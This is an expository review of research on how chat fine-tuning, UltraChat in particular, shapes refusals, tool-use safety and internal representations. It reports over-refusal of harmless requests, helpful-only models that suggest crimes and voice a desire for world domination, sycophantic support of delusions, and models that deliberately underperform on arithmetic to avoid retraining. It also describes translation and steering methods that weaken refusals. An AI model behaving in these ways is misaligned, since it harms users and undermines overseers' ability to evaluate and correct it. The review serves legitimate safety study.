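If a student trained on UltraChat refuses a request in a language other than English, the refusal must come from transfer or from the base model. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) compared released models on 200 English HarmBench requests and on versions of them across 60 languages. The table shows the harmful response rates and how often the models refused harmless requests built from the same sentences.

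| Model | Harmful answers, original English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Olmo gave no harmful answers in English but gave them to about one in seven translated requests. It is the most relevant model in the table to open chat data, but supervised fine-tuning was only one stage of its training, so the result can't be attributed to the chat data alone. Qwen, GPT-OSS, Gemma and Llama were trained on proprietary data mixtures.

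Llama was safer on translated requests, perhaps partly because it gives weaker answers in languages it handles less well. The translated requests also differ from the originals in content, because Neuwinger and colleagues removed the harmful terms from each request, translated the rest, and then filled the gaps with other harmful terms. The over-refusal figures may be too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

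An average over 60 languages can hide large differences between them. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), a model complied with 24% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. The compliance rate somewhat overstates the harm, since only 16% of the Belarusian responses were harmful.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) tested the effect of training more directly, using a safety dataset and chat models that were already aligned. Safety training in widely used languages alone worked less well than also including other languages. The practical gap was small in at least one case, since Gemma 2 9B still gave harmful answers to only 1.16% of requests in a multilingual version of AdvBench.

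If a fine-tuned model learns anything about refusing from the few refusals in UltraChat, this should carry over best to languages the base model already handles well. Developers would be unwise to rely on it for safety in languages the base model handles less well, such as Bashkir.

### Later turns of a conversation

A student model learns from extended conversations in UltraChat, but few of them can include a harmful request halfway through. Little evidence exists on direct requests of this kind for any model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a detector that looks for signs of refusal in a model's internal state. The detector fired for 93.0% of harmful requests at the start of a conversation and for 89.5% when a harmless exchange on a related subject came first. One harmless exchange therefore had little effect on the signal, but these figures aren't refusal rates.

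Longer conversations may be a bigger problem. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that the share of safe responses fell from nearly 100% at the start to about 45% by a depth of 11. But the simulated users were deliberately steering the model towards harm, so this is little evidence of how a model responds when someone asks a direct question late in a chat.

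Over-refusal can also change between turns. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tested 14 models on questions that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose. The first replies gave users between 10.5% and 37.6% of the harmless information they needed, depending on the model. When users explained their purpose in later messages, the figure rose to between 37.0% and 75.2%. For 13 of the 14 models, explaining the purpose later worked better than stating it at the start, so an early refusal evidently didn't prevent the models from helping later.

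These tests used finished chat models, so they are only indirect evidence about UltraChat. Its multi-turn format might help a model fine-tuned on it respond to clarifications, but the model also needs examples in which the assistant refuses a request and later agrees to it. UltraChat probably has few of these.

### Requests that involve tools

A model with access to tools can respond with a tool call (a structured instruction to outside software) instead of prose. Fine-tuning on written refusals makes openings like "I'm sorry" more likely, but it affects the probability of a tool call only indirectly, because the training conversations contain no tools.

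*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five released models on 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had one version for ordinary chat and another for a model with five tools, such as one for changing grades. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as those that skipped a required approval. The last column of the table is calculated from the other published rates.

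| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 44% | 29% | 41% |

In every model, the requests refused in chat led to fewer unsafe tool calls than the others did. A chat refusal therefore somewhat predicts safer tool use, though only slightly for Qwen. Command R looks safest partly because it seldom uses tools. It made calls for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

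The comparison is imperfect because the tool versions named specific tools and the chat versions didn't mention any. Some requests also used indirect wording or role-play. A system prompt with safety reminders cut the rate of unsafe tool calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that also process images. One suggested cause is that tool results accumulate and make the original harmful request less prominent. Repeating the request just before the final answer restored some refusals.

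All of these models were trained on their developers' own data mixtures. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) fine-tuned seven chat models themselves, using 80 harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. None of these examples involved tools. They then gave the models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 new harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. For comparison, they also asked for a harmless summary of each page. Before fine-tuning, every model fetched the page for at least 95% of these summary requests.

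| Model | Harmful requests with a tool call, before | After | Harmless requests with a tool call, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |

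Written refusals carried over well for Mistral Nemo and Hermes, and partly for Llama 3.1. Granite and Mistral 7B stopped using the tool, even for harmless requests, so they would have looked safe if the test had not included those requests. Qwen began to repeat tool-call tokens, so its 99% reflects a broken model. The training data may have contributed to these failures, since half of it was refusals with only eight different wordings. Each model was trained only once, so some of the differences could also be due to chance.

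Fetching a page isn't harmful in itself. Before this training, a third of the calls for harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn. Mistral 7B rarely fetched a page but still gave harmful answers to 67% of the requests, mostly from memory. For the models after training, Nawal and colleagues report only the tool calls, so it isn't clear how much the harmful answers fell.

Their training set was a small safety set with a far higher share of refusals than UltraChat, and the models were already aligned. Transfer was uneven even under those conditions, so UltraChat's few refusals are unlikely to make a student safe with tools. This problem arises mainly when a developer adds tool-use examples to a chat corpus, because a student trained on UltraChat alone isn't trained to call tools.

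### Abstention on a different kind of mistake

Training a model to admit ignorance can reduce false answers, at least on the kind of question used in training. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* whether such training works equally well for mistakes with different causes. They had base models complete 12,293 sentences about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth, then sorted the wrong answers into two classes.

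An associated error comes from a real connection in the pretraining text. For example, a model might write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name often appears near that city's. An unassociated error has no such basis, as when the model names a plausible city for someone it knows nothing about. To tell them apart, the group blocked information from flowing from the person's name to the place where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as associated.

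They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 errors of one class, replacing each wrong answer with one of ten stock ways of declining to answer. They also included 1,000 questions the model had answered correctly, with those answers unchanged. They then tested the model on 200 examples of each class of error and 200 questions it had originally answered correctly.

The model trained on unassociated errors declined 82% of the unassociated test questions but only 28% of the associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, so it spotted associated errors no better than chance. Training on associated errors hardly helped. That model declined 33% of the associated questions and 23.5% of the unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues found a similar pattern for Mistral 7B. They argue that a model produces an associated error in much the same way as it recalls a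 fact, so it has little basis for telling the two apart.

This matters most for questions about famous people. For the best known of three groups, Llama's answers were 52% correct, 14% associated errors and 34% unassociated errors. If the test rates applied to this group, training on unassociated errors would reduce wrong answers from 48% of the questions to about 16%, but it would also reduce correct answers from 52% to about 37%. About 10 of those 16 percentage points would be associated errors, which readers are probably most likely to believe.

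A model can also learn to decline when it should do something else. In tool-calling tests by Hounie and colleagues, some training methods made models better at recognising that they had no suitable tool but worse at recognising when to ask the user for missing details.

Both experiments used purpose-built data. In the one on factual errors, the abstentions matched mistakes the same model had made, which teaches abstention much better than a chat corpus does. UltraChat's "cannot" replies could teach a model to detect that a passage lacks an answer, but they would hardly help it detect errors in what it has already learned.

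### Models trained never to refuse

Some developers make helpful-only models, which comply with every request, to test what dangerous tasks a model could perform. The researchers who tested Qwen's political refusals also studied five existing models of this kind. Three were versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The others were Jinx 32B, made from Qwen3 32B, and a version of Qwen3.5 35B with its refusals removed by "abliteration", which usually means editing a model's weights directly.

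Jinx showed the worst broad misalignment, meaning harmful attitudes on questions unrelated to its training. It suggested crimes to users and expressed a desire for world domination. The edited Qwen model was somewhat misaligned, and Sonnet 4 occasionally expressed a desire for fewer restrictions. Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests, and Opus 4.5 refused some. All the models except Sonnet 4.5 reportedly went along with users' delusions, a severe form of sycophancy. Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 were also inconsistent in character, often complying with a harmful request and then expressing regret when asked about it.

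The makers of these models haven't published their training data, so the researchers also trained their own models. They fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on maths problems and harmful requests with compliant answers, then used reinforcement learning, and many of the same faults appeared. When they replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data and used only supervised fine-tuning, the models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment.

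The researchers then wrote a description of a coherent helpful-only character and added questions about it to both stages of training. This reduced the misalignment and the regret, and made the models refuse more often when a system prompt told them to. The models still often supported delusions, although the new training was partly meant to prevent this. Adding synthetic documents about the character made the models describe themselves more consistently, but these models also deliberately did worse on arithmetic tests more often when told that a good score would lead to retraining.

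*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found much less misalignment in a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. The model's developers had filtered refusals and safety-related requests out of a proprietary data mixture, then used reinforcement learning to make the model answer everything. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, all of a few narrow kinds, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, so removing refusals doesn't always damage a model's wider character.

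The style of the compliant answers may explain some of the difference. In the 2026 experiments, answers from different models to the same harmful prompts caused different amounts of misalignment. In separate informal tests, enthusiastic or openly obedient answers did far more damage than neutral instructions.

### A chat corpus that says little about values

UltraChat contains little about the assistant's values, and the filtered 200k subset probably contains even less. The test with harmless data suggests that this omission won't make a model broadly hostile. OpenAI similarly found that training on wrong answers in one narrow field caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. UltraChat contains mistakes, but they are scattered among mostly good answers.

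However, the test with harmless data started from aligned models, which already had values before this training. The same researchers also ran a test closer to fine-tuning on UltraChat, in which they trained base models only on harmless maths conversations. These models also followed instructions on other subjects, and some of them often refused harmful requests, although the training data contained no examples of refusals. Whether they refused depended on the base model. UltraChat is far more varied than a set of maths problems, but if it contains almost as little about values, the choice of base model may affect a student's refusals more than anything in the corpus.

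A model fine-tuned on UltraChat may also be inconsistent. It could write a scam message on request and then, when asked, say that scams are wrong, because the ChatGPT text it was trained on would condemn fraud in any general discussion. This is a guess, but anyone could test it by giving both prompts to the public model trained only on UltraChat.

Adding questions about the assistant's character might make the student more consistent. The helpful-only experiments suggest that developers would have to spell out many of the behaviours they want, since few followed from a general description. But Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour well beyond the subjects used in training. Their study didn't use supervised fine-tuning or an open chat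 corpus, though.

The order of training may also matter. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Brazilek and Seawell, 2026) reports that ordinary post-training can erode compassion that a model learned earlier, and that the amount of erosion depends on the subject. A developer who wants a student to keep particular values would therefore probably do better to mix examples of those values into UltraChat, or add them afterwards, than to train on them first.

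## Measurements inside the model before and after fine-tuning

Researchers compare what happens inside a base model and its fine-tuned version when both process the same text. This can help show whether fine-tuning taught the model to recognise harm or only to act on harm it already recognised. It can also help separate facts the model has lost from facts it fails to retrieve.

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token and adjusts it. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final activation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 numbers.

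*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison of this kind. It examines facts, truth, refusal and confidence in base models, models that had only SFT, and the developers' finished chat models. Its SFT models were trained on the Tulu mixtures, which combine many instruction datasets, rather than UltraChat. Nobody appears to have published the same measurements for a model trained only on UltraChat.

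### Swapping activations to find a fact

The first method, activation patching, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one place, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The prompt asks the model to label each sentence TRUE or FALSE, after four solved examples. Researchers run the true sentence and save all its activations, then run the false one. In a third run, they use the false sentence again but replace a single activation, at one token and one layer, with the saved one from the true sentence. The score for that swap is

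$$M = \log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

Suppose the model assigns the Seattle sentence a probability of 0.1 for TRUE and 0.8 for FALSE (invented figures), so $M$ is −2.08. If swapping the activation at the city's name changes these to 0.6 and 0.3, $M$ rises to 0.69 and TRUE becomes the more probable answer. That activation must carry information the model uses to classify the claim. Repeating the swap for every token and layer shows where such information is located.

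Du and colleagues made these maps for seven sets of sentences, with 25 to 487 pairs in each. The sentences covered cities, comparisons of numbers, Spanish vocabulary, negated versions of some of these, and facts taken from the Tulu training data. In both the base and SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B, swaps mattered at the subject, the object and the last token. The two models' maps had correlations between 0.979 and 0.998. The correlation was 0.997 for the facts from the training data, so the maps also agreed on material used in fine-tuning.

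Six of the seven correlations for Mistral 7B were between 0.967 and 0.997. The seventh, on negated Spanish translations, was −0.08. On those translations, the SFT model gave TRUE an average probability of 78% for false sentences, and the method can't find anything when a model labels nearly every sentence as true.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. The two sentences in a pair are identical up to the city's name, so activations before the name are the same in both runs, and swapping them has no effect in any model. At the lowest layers, swapping the activation at "Seattle" is much like replacing the word itself, so an effect there shows only that the model processed the name. Du and colleagues also set the lower half of the score range to zero, which removes small differences. Even so, single points on the Llama maps differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

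The group then swapped activations between models. Putting the base model's activations into a fine-tuned model almost always worked, while the reverse often failed. The fine-tuned model can still use the base model's representation of a fact, but it has also developed representations that the base model can't use. This result fits the idea that errors after fine-tuning often come from failing to retrieve a fact rather than from losing it, but it is weak evidence about obscure facts because the test sentences covered things the models mostly knew.

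### A direction for truth

The second method looks for a pattern across many sentences. Researchers average the activations for true sentences, average those for false ones, and subtract:

$$t = \frac{1}{n_{\text{true}}}\sum_{s\ \text{true}} h(s) - \frac{1}{n_{\text{false}}}\sum_{s\ \text{false}} h(s)$$

Here $h(s)$ is the activation at a chosen layer and token for sentence $s$, and each $n$ is a number of sentences. If activations had only two numbers, and true sentences averaged (5, 2) and false ones (1, 2), the difference would be (4, 0), so only the first number would track truth. We call $t$ a direction because it points from the false group towards the true one.

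Researchers can use a direction as a probe, classifying new sentences by how far their activations lie along it. They can also use it for steering, adding it to the activations or subtracting it while the model runs to see whether the output changes.

Du and colleagues found that the truth directions of the base, SFT and finished chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B were very similar. They also tested whether the base model's direction worked in the SFT model. For the results in the table, they computed each direction from five sets of sentences and tested it on the sixth. A steering effect of 1 would mean the model completely reversed its verdict, and 0 would mean nothing changed.

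| Test sentences | Probe accuracy in the SFT model, own direction | Base model's direction | Steering effect in the SFT model, own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 84.5% | 85.3% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Spanish translations | 98.5% | 98.9% | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Inventors | 92.0% | 93.1% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Animal classes | 96.0% | 95.6% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Chemical symbols | 94.9% | 97.0% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
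| General facts | 77.6% | 77.7% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction worked as well as the SFT model's own in every row. The SFT result comes from this one model because the group left out the Mistral SFT model, which classified the sentences no better than chance. Mistral's finished chat model gave results much like Llama's.

A preserved direction doesn't show that a model speaks truthfully. In the steering test, the SFT model called "The city of Paris is in France" false with 99% probability after the researchers pushed its activations toward "false". The measurements also test only how a model labels sentences it didn't write. A model might label "Paris is in China" correctly and still fill a biography with invented details, because nothing in SFT requires it to check its own sentences before writing them.

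Simple true-or-false sentences are also a narrow test. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the truth direction depends on the layer, the kind of task and the instructions in the prompt. When a statement required counting over a list of more than two items, probe accuracy could fall to chance, even on a subject the model knew.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on sycophantic lies. They asked a chat model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a short biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random honest answer above a random lie, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes trained on plain true and false statements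 scored 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

Post-training therefore seems to change how models represent this kind of untruth, even if the direction for plain facts doesn't change. The chat models had gone through several kinds of training, so the change can't be attributed to SFT. Ying and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all their kinds of truth and lying together worked well on each, so a general direction exists, but plain statements are a poor way to find it. Steering along their general direction made Llama 8B slightly worse at favouring correct answers to factual questions, while steering along most directions for particular kinds of truth made it slightly better. A direction can evidently be useful for reading a model's activations but have little effect on its answers.

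Similarity between directions is also hard to interpret. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It treats all the numbers in an activation equally, although most of them barely vary from one sentence to the next. Ying and colleagues weighted the comparison by $\Sigma$, a matrix describing how the test activations vary:

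$$\cos_\Sigma(a, b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}}$$

This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe for one kind of truth worked on another, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Du and colleagues used ordinary cosine similarity, so their transfer tests are stronger evidence than their similarity figures.

### Confidence

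Chat models often give their chosen tokens different probabilities than the base model would. Du and colleagues tested one possible cause, a small group of units in the last layer called entropy neurons. These have large weights but little effect on which token ranks highest. They act on the scores of all tokens together, much like a temperature setting, making the model's predictions more or less concentrated.

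To find entropy neurons, Du and colleagues took the quarter of the last layer's neurons with the largest weights, then picked the ten whose direct effect was most even across the vocabulary. All ten were the same before and after SFT in Llama 3.1 8B, as were eight of the ten in Mistral 7B. The overlapping neurons also had nearly identical weights, so the group concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence.

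That goes a little beyond the evidence. The selection uses only the model's weights, which don't show how strongly the neurons fire. The same ten neurons could respond differently to a conversation after supervised fine-tuning because earlier layers send them different inputs. The result also concerns token probabilities, not the confidence a model expresses in words.

### Why the refusal direction appears to change

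Researchers find a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Du and colleagues used 128 harmless requests from Alpaca and 128 harmful ones from AdvBench, and chose the layer and token that worked best in each model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the SFT and finished chat models.

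They also added directions to the models' activations on harmless requests to see whether this would cause refusals. The table shows how many responses began with a typical refusal phrase.

| Model | Unchanged | Own direction added | Base model's direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT on Tulu 3 data | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's chat version | 0% | 100% | 8% |
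| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat version | 3% | 68% | 27% |

Du and colleagues concluded that the refusal direction changes and transfers poorly from base to fine-tuned models. This holds for the finished chat models but is much less clear for the SFT model, where the base model's direction caused refusals 85% of the time, more often than in the base model. They treat this as an anomaly and suggest that the SFT model was simply quick to refuse. Subtracting the base direction did not change the SFT model's refusals of harmful requests, but subtracting its own direction lowered them only from 99% to 79%.

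The comparison can't show that preference training made Meta's chat version less inclined to refuse than the Tulu SFT model, as they also suggest, because the two models share only a base. A more interesting result is that the Tulu model's direction made Meta's model refuse 98% of harmless requests. Two separate rounds of training on different data seem to have produced nearly the same refusal direction.

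How the group took the measurements may explain some of the low similarity. The best position was the fourth token from the end of the prompt for the Llama base model, the second from the end for the SFT model, and the last for Meta's. The base model also saw plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead of a chat template. Activations at different tokens differ for many reasons unrelated to refusal. This can't be the whole explanation, because both Gemma directions came from the last token and the base one still transferred badly.

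Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) report what looks like the opposite result in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found a refusal direction in each of the 13 open chat models they studied. They then measured how far the activations of four base models lay along the corresponding chat model's direction, at the same token position. Harmful and harmless prompts were already clearly separated in all four.

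The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Arditi and colleagues measured the base model's activations along a direction taken from the chat model. Du and colleagues extracted a direction from the base model and tried to control a fine-tuned model with it. An invented example with two numbers per activation shows how both results can be true. The first number depends on a request's topic and wording, and the second on whether the request is harmful.

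Harmful requests differ from harmless ones by (10, 1) on average in the base model and by (0, 10) in the chat model, so the cosine similarity of the two directions is only 0.10. But the chat model's direction also separates the two groups in the base model by 1 unit, and if individual requests vary by only about 0.2 along it, the groups hardly overlap. Adding the base direction to the chat model raises the second coordinate by only 1, which is too little to cause a refusal.

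On this reading, the base model already represents harm, and fine-tuning makes that signal much larger and connects it to refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself, which would also fit the results of Response Tuning.

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) took the refusal direction from the chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B and used it to both cause and prevent refusals in the base versions. Together with the results of Du and colleagues, who later used the same two model pairs, this shows that the direction works when moved from chat to base but works poorly from base to chat. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training strengthens a mechanism that these base models already use when they refuse. They report a contrary pattern for LLaMA 7B, whose pretraining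 text predates ChatGPT, so the mechanism in newer base models may come partly from chatbot text on the web.

Two directions with low cosine similarity can still serve the same function. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several quite different directions that made a model refuse about equally often, though in different styles.

UltraChat probably has too few refusals of dangerous requests to change the refusal direction as much as the Tulu 3 mixture did. If an UltraChat model separates harmful from harmless requests as well as Mistral 7B does but rarely refuses, it can detect harm but lacks the link from detecting it to refusing. Adding that link might then take few safety examples, which would fit the finding that a few hundred can be enough.

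### Character traits from pretraining

The same subtraction works for character traits. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) applied it to 17 checkpoints, or saved copies, from the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. Base models don't follow instructions to play a role, so the researchers described a character called Alex, for instance as harmful or harmless, and had the model continue a story about him. For each of four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor), they subtracted the average activations for one kind of continuation from those for the other.

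Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, about as soon as the model could write coherent text, although the direction for humour developed much more slowly than the one for evil. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining. They still steered the chat model towards the same traits after it had been through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

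SFT weakened the effect of steering only for impoliteness. Steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective at the DPO stage. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think this is because SFT demonstrations are polite, while preference data contains explicit signals against harmful content. UltraChat might likewise make a student model more polite without making it much harder to steer towards harm, though OLMo 3's SFT data was a different mixture. These figures measure how far steering moves a model, not how evil or sycophantic it is in an ordinary conversation.

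The main results also held for Apertus 8B, another open model, except that directions for evil found during most of its pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version. Later training can therefore make an early trait much harder to bring out.

The assistant character also seems to originate in pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction that separates a chat model's usual assistant character from other roles. Steering the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along this direction tended to make them describe themselves as helpful kinds of people. The direction's association with being an AI apparently came later. A model fine-tuned on UltraChat may therefore take its helpfulness largely from characters in the pretraining text, and learn from the ChatGPT replies in the dataset mainly that this helper is a language model.

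Refusal depends partly on character too. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered two chat models towards a compliant character. Refusals of harmful requests almost disappeared in one model and fell by more than half in the other. Cancelling that character's direction brought the refusals back, but cancelling a random direction did not. Many of the responses that weren't refusals were incoherent, so the harmful response rate rose by less than the refusal rate fell.

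The compliant direction was nearly at right angles to both the refusal direction and the assistant axis. Compliance is therefore a separate trait, and an assistant can comply with harmful requests while keeping its usual character and its internal signal of harm. Harmless fine-tuning could weaken refusals this way, because thousands of dialogues in which the assistant does whatever the user asks might strengthen the compliant character and leave the recognition of harm intact. Nobody seems to have tested this by measuring the compliant direction before and after training on a chat corpus.

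### Which layers change

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used a score that is 1 when two models arrange the same texts in the same way. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then dropped to about 0.94 at the final layer. The average activation also moved sharply in the last five layers. These layers turn the model's internal state into a choice of words, so one would expect a change of style to appear there, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts.

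The group also swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT models. In OLMo 2 13B, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. These differences are too small to be good evidence about which layers matter. The difference was larger when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B with LoRA. The model scored 37.5% on GSM8K when they restricted the changes to a block of upper-middle layers, and 28% when they spread the changes over all layers.

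Of the measurements in this section, only those by Harada and colleagues include UltraChat, which was one of their ten training sets. In their models too, the weights changed most in the upper layers. But the size of the change about 60% of the way up best predicted improvement on benchmarks, and the fine-tuned models' activations began to differ clearly from the base models' at about the same depth. The largest changes are therefore not the most useful, and a model can learn more from SFT than new wording. These are correlations across many models and datasets, so they don't isolate UltraChat's effect.

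Their benchmarks also included no harmful requests, so other layers could matter most for refusals. Zhong and Li found that the compliant character affected refusals in the later layers, after the model had detected the harm. If SFT on a chat corpus makes its largest changes in those layers, it could change whether a model refuses with little effect on what it detects as harmful.
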